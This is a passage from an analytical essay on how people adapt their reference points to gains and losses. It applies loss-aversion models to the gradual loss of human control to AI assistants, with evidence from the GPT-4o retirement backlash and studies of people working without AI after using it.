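Some evidence on serious losses covers a longer period. Chao and colleagues cite research by Catherine Eckel and two colleagues on people who fled Hurricane Katrina. The evacuees were unusually willing to take risks soon after the storm, but less willing ten months later. Their reference point may have fallen in the meantime, though their risk-taking could have changed for other reasons, and there was no comparison with a gain of similar size.

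A single measurement doesn't show how adaptation will continue. In the first questionnaire, $3.49 of the gap created by the $6 loss remained after the imagined month. If the reference point kept closing 42 percent of the remaining gap every month, only about $0.23 would be left after six months. If people instead kept a permanent attachment to the purchase price, as the students studied by Baucells and colleagues seemed to, the gap could still be $3.49.

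## Why losses might be absorbed more slowly, and what speeds their acceptance

Whether the rest of that $3.49 gap ever closes may depend on why people are slow to adapt to losses. Researchers have proposed two explanations. One is that keeping the old reference point spares people pain, which gives them a reason to keep it. The other is that people aren't paying attention to their new situation, in which case anything that draws their attention to it could help them adapt faster.

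### Mental bookkeeping

Arkes and colleagues build on the economist Richard Thaler's idea of mental accounting. Thaler argued that people sort their gains and losses into separate mental accounts in whatever way makes them happiest. Because the value function flattens, they are better off counting gains one at a time and lumping losses together, as with the two $100 losses that hurt less when both were measured from the same reference point.

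On this view, a person who moves her reference point closes part of an old account. She feels the distance between the old reference point and the new one as a gain or a loss there and then, and measures whatever comes next from the new one. Arkes and colleagues work this through for the winning share in their paid experiment, which cost $20, had risen to $26 and would end at either $30 or $22 with equal chances. With an exponent of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25:

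- If her reference point stays at $20, she will end with a gain of $10 or $2, which is worth 0.5 × 7.59 + 0.5 × 1.84 = 4.71 units.
- If it moves to $22, she books a gain of $2 at once, worth 1.84 units, and then has an even chance of another $8 or nothing. The total is 1.84 + 0.5 × 6.23 = 4.96 units.

Moving the reference point is better because it splits the possible $10 gain into two smaller ones. The losing share had fallen to $14 and would end at $18 or $10. If her reference point drops from $20 to $18, the move also splits a possible $10 loss in two, but splitting a loss makes it worse. The table extends the calculation to larger moves.

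| Movement of the reference point toward the new price | Share that rose to $26 | Share that fell to $14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.71 | −10.60 |
| $2 | 4.96 | −11.15 |
| $4 | 3.74 | −12.14 |
| $6 (complete adaptation) | 2.72 | −13.01 |

So the account predicts a shift of $2 after the gain and none after the loss, but the students' reference points moved by more than $5 in both cases. Arkes and colleagues attribute the difference to the "tug of reality", meaning that people can't ignore the current price even when ignoring it would make them feel better.

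That is plausible, but then the pull of reality has to explain most of the result. After the gain, complete adaptation is worth less than no adaptation, because the lower price is a loss from a reference point of $26. The wish to feel good therefore can't explain why the students adapted that far. It also gives them only slightly more reason to avoid complete adaptation after a loss than after a gain, since complete adaptation is worth 2.4 units less than the best choice after the loss and 2.2 units less after the gain. Arkes and colleagues don't specify how strong the pull of reality is, so their account can fit almost any pair of shifts as long as the one after the gain is larger.

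The ranking also depends on the assumption that lowering the reference point hurts. If she could drop it to $14 without feeling the $6 loss, the next price would leave her only about 2.1 units worse off on average, instead of 10.6, and she ought to adapt at once. Arkes and colleagues defend the assumption with Drazen Prelec and George Loewenstein's argument that closing an account is immediately gratifying if it shows a profit and immediately miserable if it shows a loss. People would then adapt slowly to a loss because they would have to admit it first.

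### Attention and goals

Susan Grant, Ying Xie and Dilip Soman instead explain the difference by the investor's goals. LeCompte's *Reference Price Adjustments for Winners and Losers* summarises their four laboratory experiments with 60 to 95 university students. An investor whose share has risen thinks about selling at a profit, so she follows the price closely and updates her reference point. If the share has fallen, she wants to break even, so she waits and keeps the price she paid as her reference point. The students also remembered the price paths of winning shares more accurately than those of losing ones.

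If this is right, the purchase price of a losing share acts as a goal, like a marathon runner's target time. A goal doesn't necessarily fade when someone repeatedly fails to reach it, so an investor might stop adapting to her loss until she gives up on recovering the purchase price.

The bookkeeping account doesn't predict the difference in memory, since it concerns how people feel about a price and not whether they can recall it. But both explanations could be true of the same person, because someone who hates to admit a loss may avoid looking at it and so remember the price poorly.

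Attention is unlikely to fully explain the asymmetry either. In the share-price experiments, students read the new price of a losing share immediately before they answered, and they still adapted less than students with a winning one. In a working paper, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi assume that looking at a portfolio speeds up adaptation, and they predict that investors look more often when the market is up. Arkes and colleagues point out that the asymmetry in their own experiments appeared without any movement in the wider market.

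### Closing the account

Selling should speed adaptation to a loss under either explanation, because the seller has to book the loss and can no longer hope that this holding will recover. Selling a share and buying it back increased adaptation in several of the share-price experiments, but not all. *Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) cites related evidence on the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning shares too early and keep losing ones too long. The effect shrank when Martin Weber and Colin Camerer had every share in an experimental market sold automatically after each period.

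Those sales were forced. A voluntary sale could also be a sign that the owner had already accepted her loss. The usual value function suggests this, because someone who has fully adapted has no reason to gamble on a recovery. Lee, Kräussl and colleagues (2010), in *Why Do Investors Sell Losers?*, argue nearly the opposite. They think the usual function suits one-off decisions better than a series of them. In their account, an investor who expects a share to fall further, and who still feels most of the loss so far, sees little value in holding on, so she should be the most likely to sell.

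In an experiment testing this, participants repeatedly decided whether to hold or sell. Pessimists were more likely to sell, and the combination of pessimism and adaptation affected decisions, as the theory implied. Participants' reference points also fell further as their total loss grew and as they spent longer in a losing position. This is some evidence that people keep adapting to a loss over time instead of stopping after the first partial adjustment, although it comes from a laboratory and not from years of living with a loss.

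In records of real trades, too, a sale seems to be a poor sign that an investor has accepted a loss. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Trading Responses to Past Returns and the Disposition Effect*, found that investors who had bought recently were much more likely to sell an investment with a big loss than one with a small loss. They think investors' beliefs about future prices could explain this. An investor may sell because her forecast has changed, even though she minds the loss as much as ever.

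So a sale seems to be more reliable as a way to help people accept a loss than as a sign that they have already accepted it. Many losses outside markets have no equivalent of a sale. For example, a person whose skill fades a little each year never reaches a day when she has to acknowledge the loss.

### Gambling to get back to the start

People who have not accepted a loss tend to take risks they would otherwise refuse. Arkes and colleagues give the example of an investor who bought a share for $30. It has dropped to $20, and she expects it to rise or fall by $5 with equal chances. If her reference point has moved to $20, holding is worth about −2.6 units on Tversky and Kahneman's curve and selling is worth zero, so she sells. If her reference point is still $30, holding is worth −16.8 and selling −17.1, so she holds.

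Her preference for holding is slight here, but it is stronger when the gamble could recover her whole loss. For example, an even chance of $30 or $10 is worth −15.7 to her. Arkes and colleagues expect that the same failure to close an account leads people to put more money into failing projects, which economists call the sunk cost effect.

Some studies of actual gambling find that people take more risk after a loss, while others find that they take less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, tried to reconcile these findings by separating realized losses, where money has changed hands, from paper losses, where it has not. He found that people took less risk after a realized loss and more after a paper loss.

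Merkle and colleagues repeated Imas's main experiment with 203 people. Each could stake up to €2 on each of four throws of a die. One of the six numbers paid seven times the stake, and the other five lost it. After the third throw, some participants settled up while others carried their results forward on paper. Among people who had lost, those who had settled staked 16 cents less on the last throw than those who had not, compared with 38 cents less in Imas's experiment. The 16-cent difference could easily have been due to chance.

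Stakes fell after a realized loss, as Imas had found. They did not clearly rise after a paper loss, so his finding that people chase their losses failed to replicate.

Merkle and colleagues then gave 304 more people bets that won more often but paid less and, as they had predicted, found no reliable difference between paper and realized results. The chance of breaking even is much of what tempts people to keep gambling, and a sevenfold prize can recover three lost stakes in one throw, while a smaller prize often can't. A loss that people haven't accepted may therefore lead them to gamble mainly when a single lucky outcome could undo it.

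People also raise their stakes after unsettled gains, so higher stakes don't always mean that someone hasn't accepted a loss. In the dice game, people with paper gains staked 22 cents more than people who had received their winnings, and they almost never risked more than they had won. Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021), in *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, found that slot-machine players in a real casino took more risk during a visit after both paper losses and paper gains. The model in *Dynamic Trading with Reference Point Adaptation and Loss Aversion* produces a similar V-shaped pattern, in which an investor's best holding of shares grows with the size of past gains and past losses.

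Caution after a realized loss is also ambiguous. The person may have accepted the loss and be starting afresh. But some economists argue that a loss hurts more when it comes soon after another. If so, she may be risking less because the first loss still hurts.

### When the comparison changes

The bookkeeping account makes losses look stubborn, since people protect themselves by holding on to the old level. Voichek and Novemsky, in *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast*, found a respect in which losses are easier to change than gains. Across eight studies with 4,999 participants, the pain of a bad outcome depended more on what people compared it with than the pleasure of a good one did. (They use "reference point" for any outcome that people compare with their own, even one that doesn't divide gains from losses.)

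In the first study, people imagined winning or losing $20 on a coin toss while others played for $2, $20 or $100. The size of the other bets clearly affected how painful they thought losing would be, but had no detectable effect on how much they expected to enjoy winning.

The pattern also appeared with small sums of real money. Participants bet 40 cents on a coin toss after learning that the most anyone could be given to bet was either 50 cents or $5. On a scale from 1 to 7, losers rated their pain at 3.93 when the maximum was 50 cents and 2.77 when it was $5. Winners rated their pleasure at 6.09 and 5.91, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The pleasure ratings were close to the top of the scale, which may have hidden some of the effect.

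Another study is harder to interpret. People who imagined having $10 in their pocket expected to mind losing $8 far more than people who imagined having $50, while the pleasure they expected from gaining $8 hardly differed. But someone who loses $8 out of $10 may be unable to buy lunch, so the stronger reaction may reflect lost consumption utility as well as an unfavorable comparison with the reference point.

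Voichek and Novemsky attribute the asymmetry to attention. People look harder for a comparison when something bad happens, as a driver with a parking ticket might check the fine on the next car. When the researchers told participants to think about the comparison, or had them judge a loss before a gain, they could no longer detect the asymmetry. In the study that gave explicit instructions, the direct test of whether the instructions changed the asymmetry fell short of significance, but the change was clear when the researchers pooled three such studies.

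This seems to contradict the finding by Grant and colleagues that people pay less attention to losing shares, but both can be true if the attention goes to different things. An investor can think constantly about the $30 she paid for a share and hardly notice whether it now trades at $22 or $19.

A person may feel much better about a loss once she compares it with a larger one, such as one that other people have suffered. She may also go on minding a loss because her neighbours escaped it. If her reference point does fall, her relief could be greater than the pleasure she would lose by getting used to an equal gain. But if losses make people pay more attention to their reference point, they may keep the old one in mind for longer, which could be one cause of slow adaptation.

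Voichek and Novemsky's studies can't show how fast people adapt to gains or losses. The researchers supplied the comparison and collected the ratings within a single session, so participants didn't have to adapt to anything.

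## What the models predict when convenience rises and human control falls

Most experiments on adaptation changed only one thing, usually a price or a payment, once or twice. AI can change both convenience and human control, and it keeps changing them. An example has to use invented numbers, but we can still use it to test whether adapting quickly to gains and slowly to losses would lead people to give up control quietly.

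Suppose that every month, a woman's AI assistant gives her one more unit of convenience and takes away one unit of control. A unit of each has the same consumption utility, so her total consumption utility stays constant and only her gain-loss utility changes. Her gain weight is 1 and her λ is 2. Her separate reference points for convenience and control each follow the partial-adjustment rule, with a_G = 0.5 for convenience and a_L = 0.1 for control.

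### A gap that settles instead of closing

After a single change, the gap between outcome and reference point shrinks toward zero. Here the outcome moves by another unit every month while the reference point follows behind. If the gap this month is g, a share a of it closes before next month, and then the next change adds one unit:

- g(next) = (1 − a) × g + 1

The gap stops growing once the reference point moves as far each month as the outcome does. That happens when a × g = 1, so the steady gap is 1/a. For this woman it is 2 units of convenience and 10 units of control. Because losses count double, she ends up with a felt gain of 2 and a felt loss of 20. The table shows how her feelings move toward these levels, measured just after each month's change.

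| Month | Felt gain in convenience | Felt loss of control | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 8.2 | −6.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 13.0 | −11.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 17.6 | −15.6 |
| Eventually | 2.0 | 20.0 | −18.0 |

If people adapt faster to gains than to losses, that alone predicts growing discontent as convenience rises and control falls. They soon take each new convenience for granted, but they lose control faster than they can get used to the losses.

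Most of her discontent comes from slow adaptation, not loss aversion. If both rates were 0.5, the felt gain would be 2 and the felt loss only 4. The felt loss is λ × a_G/a_L times the felt gain, so with the original rates, the convenience would outweigh the loss only if her λ were below 0.2. But the rate of 0.1 is an extreme choice. With the monthly rates implied by Arkes and colleagues' first questionnaire, 0.71 after gains and 0.42 after losses, the felt gain settles at 1.4 and the felt loss at 4.8, which leaves her still discontented, but much less so.

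The worry about gradual change is partly right. The gap never exceeds 10 units, however much control she loses. After 50 months she has lost 50 units, but the gap is only about 10, which λ doubles to a felt loss of about 20. Losing all 50 at once would have produced a felt loss of 100. If the decline then stopped, her felt loss would fall below 2 after another 22 months, so she could come to accept a much lower level of control.

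### What quiet acceptance would need

While her control is declining, she accepts the decline quietly only if some of these assumptions are wrong. For example, she might expect to lose control. If her reference point is what she expected, and she correctly expects to lose one unit each month, her reference point falls as fast as her control and the gap between them is always zero. She also stops feeling the convenience as a gain, because she expected that too.

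In Kőszegi and Rabin's 2009 model, an expected decline still hurts when the news of it arrives. Suppose a person learns in December that she will trade one more unit of control for convenience each month for ten months, starting in January. She will be one unit of control short in the first month, two in the second and ten in the last, for a total of 55. If news about every month had full weight, and losses counted twice as much as gains, she would feel a loss of 110 in December from the control and a gain of 55 from the convenience.

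News about distant months probably has less weight. Kőszegi and Rabin conjecture that the weight drops sharply at first and then levels off, so that bad news about tomorrow hurts considerably less than bad news about today, but bad news about 116 days away hurts about as much as bad news about 117 days away. If a month k months away has a weight of 1/(1 + k), she feels a loss of 16 and a gain of 8. If the weight halves with each further month, she feels a loss of only 4 and a gain of 2. Someone who cares little about distant news could therefore feel hardly any pain on learning of a long decline.

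Someone who has always expected the decline in control feels even less loss. For example, a person who grew up assuming that machines would make most decisions would get no bad news when they did.

Expectations might also fall further than control does. In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato propose that a politician can gain support by threatening democratic norms and then partly retreating. Suppose voters think he is equally likely to take away 10 units of control or 4. They expect to lose 7, so if he takes only 4, they feel a gain of 3. If gain-loss utility has twice the weight of consumption utility, their total utility is −4 + 6 = 2, compared with 0 if he had never made the threat. Grillo and Prato give the example of Matteo Salvini, whose party in Italy almost doubled its support in little over a year while he made unpopular attacks on judges, the press and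 the president, though its support could have grown for other reasons. A company that announced a large transfer of decisions to AI and then settled for a smaller one might benefit in the same way.

An experiment on American voters counts against this prediction. *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung, 2025) asked 4,234 people to imagine a governor who shared their party and their policy views. In three of the four groups, he took six undemocratic steps, such as drawing electoral districts to favour his party. After each step, participants said whether they would vote to remove him. If a harsh start lowers expectations, starting with the worst step should have protected him. But when he started with the worst step, 52 percent voted to remove him after it, compared with 30 percent when he started with the mildest.

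In all three groups, only 18 to 19 percent never voted to remove him, compared with 40 percent in the fourth group, where his actions were controversial but not undemocratic. So most people did not accept a gradual erosion, even by a governor they agreed with. But they read a plain description of every step, and all six came in one survey, so they had no time to get used to the changes.

Outside a survey, people may not notice most of what they lose. If the woman with the assistant notices a share w of her lost control, her balance settles at 2 − 20w, so she is content only if she notices less than a tenth of the loss. She would also be content if she noticed all of it but valued it at less than a tenth of what the example assumes. With both adjustment rates at 0.5, her balance is 2 − 4w, and she would be content if she noticed less than half of the loss.

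People seem to overlook some early steps toward losing control. Clayton (2022) found in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding* that Americans see actions that make a later power grab possible as much less threatening than the power grab itself. The equivalent for AI might be an office that stops training staff to do a task by hand. People there still make the decisions, but any they later lose to AI will be harder to take back.

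Failing to notice a loss is different from adapting to it, because calm that depends on inattention could end suddenly. Suppose the woman notices nothing for 20 months, so her reference point for control stays where it began. If someone then shows her everything she has lost, she faces a gap of 20 units and a felt loss of 40. If she had noticed each step, her felt loss by then would be 17.6.

The remaining possibility is that people adapt quickly to losses. With a λ of 2, this alone would at best let her break even. If her reference point caught up completely every month, the newest unit of lost control would still feel like a loss of 2, which equals the felt gain. The balance is positive when w × λ × a_G is less than a_L. Moderately fast adaptation to losses, combined with some inattention, easily meets this condition. With an a_L of 0.5, for instance, she is content if she notices a third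 of the loss.

### Getting control back

Suppose now that the assistant made its whole change at once and she can undo it, giving up 10 units of convenience to restore 12 units of control. In consumption utility alone, this is worth 2 to her. Whether she accepts depends on her reference points:

- If both have moved to her present situation, restoring control is a gain of 12 and giving up convenience is a loss of 20. The change is worth 2 + 12 − 20 = −6, and she refuses.
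- If her reference point for control is still at its old level, restoring control removes a felt loss of 24. The change is worth 2 + 24 − 20 = 6, and she accepts.

Both calculations assume she has fully adapted to the convenience. The next table shows both reference points from the day of the change onward, with a_G fixed at 0.5.

| Months since the change | Value of reversing it, a_L = 0.1 | Value of reversing it, a_L = 0.5 |
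|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | −3.3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −5.7 |
| 7 | −0.2 | −5.8 |
| 12 | −2.6 | −6.0 |

If she adapts slowly to losing control, she stays willing to reverse the change for six months instead of one. Adapting quickly to the convenience makes her less willing, because she would soon hate to lose the assistant. After a year she refuses whether she adapts to the loss slowly or quickly, even though reversing the change would still raise her consumption utility. So a refusal that late is poor evidence that giving up control was good for her.

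This calculation assumes that reference points follow experience. If they follow expectations instead, her choice depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to keep the assistant, restoring control is worth −6, as before, so she keeps it. If she expects to restore control, keeping the assistant would lower her consumption utility by 2 units and bring an unexpected gain of 10 in convenience and a felt loss of 24 in control. The total is −2 + 10 − 24 = −16, so she restores control.

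Each plan is a personal equilibrium, just as buying and not buying the shoes both were. Restoring control is preferred because it has more consumption utility, but she may not settle on it. With these values of λ and the gain weight, both plans are personal equilibria whenever giving up the 10 units of convenience would restore between 6.7 and 15 units of control. At the lower end of that range, people could get stuck in the opposite mistake, giving up convenience that was worth more to them than the control they restored.

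She may also be unsure whether control will be restored. If she gives restoration a probability of q, restoring control is worth −6 + 22q more to her than keeping the assistant, so she wants to restore it once q exceeds about 27 percent. Telling people that a change is irreversible could therefore make them less willing to reverse it, even if the claim was false when they first heard it. A trial period with a fixed decision date might make them more willing, by preserving some expectation that control will return.

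People have made a similar trade between money and privacy. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh a gift card for filling in a survey. Some received a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous and others a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, and each woman could swap her card for the other kind. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1 percent kept it. Of those who started with the $12 card, only 9.7 percent swapped it for the anonymous one.

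With a gain weight of 1 and a λ of 2, a woman who values anonymity at $1.33 to $3 should keep whichever card she has. The results fit the model if about 42 percent of the shoppers were in that range. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that such behaviour could produce a "vicious (or virtuous) circle", in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less and so give more of it away. But the shoppers had held their cards for only a few minutes, so the experiment shows that the starting point matters but doesn't show that anyone adapted. Being handed a particular card may also have mattered more than expecting to keep it, as with Heffetz and List's mugs and pens.

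*How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019) reports a survey of 2,416 Americans in which the typical person would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would want $80 a month to allow access to it. Loss aversion can hardly explain a gap that large. A λ of 2 makes willingness to accept 2.25 times willingness to pay, and a ratio of 16 would need a λ of 7. Acquisti and colleagues relay a suggestion by the marketing professor Shane Frederick that sellers may name a high price to signal that their dignity is not for sale, while buyers may name a low one because they object to having to pay for full privacy. If people treat control the same way, the prices they name in surveys may reflect protest more than what they would do.

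### Observations that would tell the cases apart

Several of these situations look like acceptance from the outside. The table lists what a researcher should see in each one if control keeps falling.

| Situation | Feelings as control falls | Reaction when someone points out the whole loss | Response to the offer of 12 units of control for 10 of convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| She adapts slowly | A felt loss that builds up | Little change | Accepts, unless most of the loss is old |
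| She expected the decline | Little or none, because the pain came with the news | Little change | Refuses |
| She has not noticed it | None | Sudden distress | Refuses at first, but may accept once she knows |
| She does not value control | None | None | Refuses |
| She adapts quickly | A brief felt loss after each step | Little change | Refuses, except soon after a large loss |

Four of the five women would usually refuse the offer, so a refusal alone reveals little about their reasons. The timing of their feelings is more informative, and a researcher would need to record how they feel when they first hear of a change, when it happens and some months later. Asking for their willingness to accept before anything changes would identify those who never valued control. An unexpected pause in the decline would also help distinguish the woman who expected to lose another unit, who would feel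 the pause as a gain, from the slow adapter, who would only feel her loss fade a little.

Research on the weather suggests that counting complaints is a poor substitute for these measurements. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* compared temperature trends across the continental United States with more than 2 billion social media posts. People soon stopped remarking on temperatures that would once have seemed extreme, but those temperatures continued to lower the mood of their posts. The public could likewise stop talking about lost control while still minding it. Asking people only whether AI had been on their minds lately would miss this.

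### Where the illustration is weakest

Human control may not be a single quantity. It includes making decisions, checking them and reversing them, and an AI system can affect each of these differently. Suppose losses count twice as much as gains, and an assistant takes away 3 units of a user's decision-making but keeps such clear records that she gains 2 units of checking. If she experiences control as one thing, her net loss of 1 feels like a loss of 2. If she experiences decision-making and checking separately, she feels a loss of 6 and a gain of 2, which is a net loss of 4.

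The assumption that people judge convenience and control separately matters even more. A person who thinks only about how smoothly her affairs run may count a unit of convenience gained and a unit of control lost as no change. She would then feel no loss, however fast she adapts, and the models would no longer predict growing discontent. Researchers would first have to find out whether people experience the two as distinct.

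People also differ in λ. For a gain-seeking woman with a λ of 0.5 and the original adjustment rates, the felt loss from a continuing decline settles at 5, still more than her felt gain of 2. If she expects to keep the assistant, she wants to restore control, because doing so is worth 2 + 12 − 5 = 9 to her. If she expects to restore control, she wants to keep the assistant, because that is worth −2 + 10 − 6 = 2. She would therefore abandon either plan, since the option she doesn't expect always feels better. Kőszegi and Rabin avoid this case by assuming that λ is above 1. Surveys suggest that gain-seeking people are too common to ignore, although nobody knows how λ for control is distributed.

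The calculations describe one person's feelings and choices. She can cancel her own assistant, but she can't restore human judgement to a hospital or a tax office by herself, so the probability she gives to that reversal depends on what she expects other people to do. If everyone thinks the probability is below 27 percent, nobody wants the reversal, although everyone would want it if they all thought it likely.

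Even widespread discontent may change nothing if people have no way to act on it. Yeung points out that removing a governor requires a law allowing recall elections, an actual recall election, and voters willing to remove him. The experiment supplied the law and the election, and measured only voters' willingness.

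## How quickly AI convenience becomes what people expect

The woman with the assistant got used to half of each new convenience within a month, but that rate was an assumption. One way to find out whether real people have got used to AI is to see what happens when they lose access to it.

Suppose the assistant is worth 10 units of consumption utility to her. If her reference point hasn't moved since she got it, she also feels a gain of 10, and losing the assistant lowers her total utility from 20 to zero. If she has fully adapted, she no longer feels the gain, and losing the assistant lowers her total utility from 10 to −20.

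She would object in both cases, so her objection is weak evidence that her reference point has moved. But she would end up feeling worse than she did before she had the assistant only if she had adapted to it. To detect that, a researcher needs to know how she felt beforehand, or how similar people who never had an assistant feel.

### The removal of GPT-4o

The best-known withdrawal involved GPT-4o, the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many complained, and one complaint on Reddit collected 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that on 12 August chief executive Sam Altman announced the model's return. It came back for all paying users, and VentureBeat quotes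 Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth and conversational style. It argued that newer models now had similar qualities and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

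*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o during the first removal of GPT-4o. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

These people had clearly expected GPT-4o to be there, but most of them had lost one model's manner rather than the convenience of AI, because GPT-5 could still answer their questions and draft their letters. In its account of research on companion chatbots, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the protest as grief over a broken attachment, not a considered judgement about lost capability. The users who had built their work around GPT-4o are more relevant to how quickly convenience becomes an expectation, but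 they also faced switching costs. Someone who has spent months learning which prompts suit one model has to start again with the next, which is a nuisance whatever her reference point.

Some people also minded losing the choice. Of the posts that mentioned this loss, 27.7 percent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. The share was 52 percent in posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", though Lai found only 31 of these.

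It is hard to say how many users felt this way. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, but they came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten posts each. OpenAI's figure of 0.1 percent also suggests a small minority, but GPT-4o had come back only for paying users, so its share among people who could choose it was presumably higher. Most users' silence isn't evidence that they adapted, since some may have liked GPT-5 from the start or never noticed the change.

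Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts by the reasons given for keeping GPT-4o. Of the 22,879 posts that included a reason, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent the model's style and the quality of its answers, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 11 percent mentioned personalised help or a shared history of work.

The timing of the posts is more revealing. Their number rose quickly after the January announcement but peaked around the retirement. In Kőszegi and Rabin's 2009 model, people feel the pain of a loss they know is coming when they learn of it, so the posts should have peaked at the announcement. The later peak might mean that users' reference points had only partly adjusted in two weeks. But OpenAI had already given in once, so users could reasonably hope it would do so again, and the retirement would then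 have been partly a surprise. Campaigners also have a reason to post most on the day that will attract the most attention.

Posting then gradually declined, which could mean that people had adapted to the loss or that the campaign's members had given up.

### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

A better example of people losing AI help altogether is a study begun in August 2025 by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The study had trouble keeping its participants. It followed an experiment in early 2025 in which experienced software developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The new study had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. They listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

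METR (2026) reports that 30 to 50 percent of the developers it surveyed said they were holding back some tasks from its study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, though METR doesn't say how many. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot when "I was more used to taking an Uber".

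That remark is close to a definition of a shifted reference point. But walking across a city was just as slow before Uber existed, so the remark may only reflect how slow it is. Another developer admitted to withholding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Anybody might avoid those, particularly as METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. If a developer values her time at $100 an hour, the 18 extra hours would leave her $900 better off at the old rate and $900 worse off at the new one. She would take part in the first study and avoid the second without any change in her reference point.

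METR thinks the pay cut contributed, but the main cause was developers' higher expectations of how much AI would speed them up. These expectations are beliefs about AI's usefulness, which can differ from reference points. A developer can correctly believe that AI saves her 18 hours and still be delighted every time it does, which means her reference point hasn't adjusted to match her belief. Lost skill is a less likely explanation because the developers had a median of ten years' experience, although some may have been out of practice.

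The missing tasks made the study's main result unreliable. Developers from the original group now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR believes both estimates understate the benefit, because developers probably held back the tasks where AI helps most. It is changing the study's design.

The reluctance grew in less than a year, but AI coding tools also improved a great deal over those months, so the change may reflect better tools rather than fast adaptation. A developer who wouldn't give up the tools of late 2025 might have happily given up those of early 2025, however long she had used them.

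### Working alone after working with AI

An experiment can give people the same tool for the same length of time and compare them with a group that goes without it. Yukun Liu and four colleagues ran four such studies with more than 3,500 people and published them in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while others did both alone (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

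People who had used ChatGPT reported less intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work for its own sake, once they had to work without it. It fell by 11 percent on average across the studies, and boredom rose by 20 percent. People who had worked alone throughout stayed fairly steady, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, a reprint of the researchers' own summary. Tiredness therefore can't explain the change, and people don't lose much skill by using ChatGPT for one email.

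The researchers argue that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most interesting, so people feel disconnected from their work. This explains why using ChatGPT might be dull, but it explains less clearly why people would be bored afterwards, when they have the interesting parts back. A reference point that had already moved towards easier work would explain this better, because ordinary effort would then feel like a loss. However, the summary describes no test that could distinguish this from a simpler contrast between two tasks.

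The studies also measured people's sense of control, the feeling of being the one who does the work. It fell when they used ChatGPT and recovered when they worked alone, but the recovery didn't make the work enjoyable. This resembles the earlier reversal example, in which a woman who has got used to convenience refuses to trade it for more control. But a rating of control doesn't show whether people experience its return as a gain, and control may matter little in a task like writing a Facebook post, since few people care much about who writes one.

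People's behavior may be more informative than their reports of boredom. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the sidebar without warning and gave participants three more. A comparison group worked on all 15 without help. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay was fixed, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as a sign of giving up.

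They then repeated the experiment with a slightly different design. The table shows what happened on the last three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 305 people | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Repeat, 585 people | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |

The differences in the original were 0.45 standard deviations for solving and 0.27 for skipping. In the repeat they were 0.20 and 0.10, and the difference in skipping could easily have been chance.

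The repeat is more trustworthy than the original experiment. In the original, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could meet that requirement by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 with AI. The remaining comparison group was therefore probably already better at fractions than the AI group. In the repeat, everyone took a short test before any AI was available, and exclusions were about equal in the two groups.

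How people used the AI seems to matter. In the repeat study, 61 percent said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later skipped 13 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints skipped 5 percent, slightly fewer than the comparison group. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

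Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. If so, the participants' reference point for effort had shifted, and working through a fraction by hand felt like a loss. But the comparison group had also just practised on a dozen problems, while the people who copied answers had not. Problems take more effort when people are out of practice, so they may skip them even if their reference point hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues didn't test these two explanations against each other. They could do so by giving everyone the same practice and varying only whether people expect to keep the AI.

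### What people would want for giving it up

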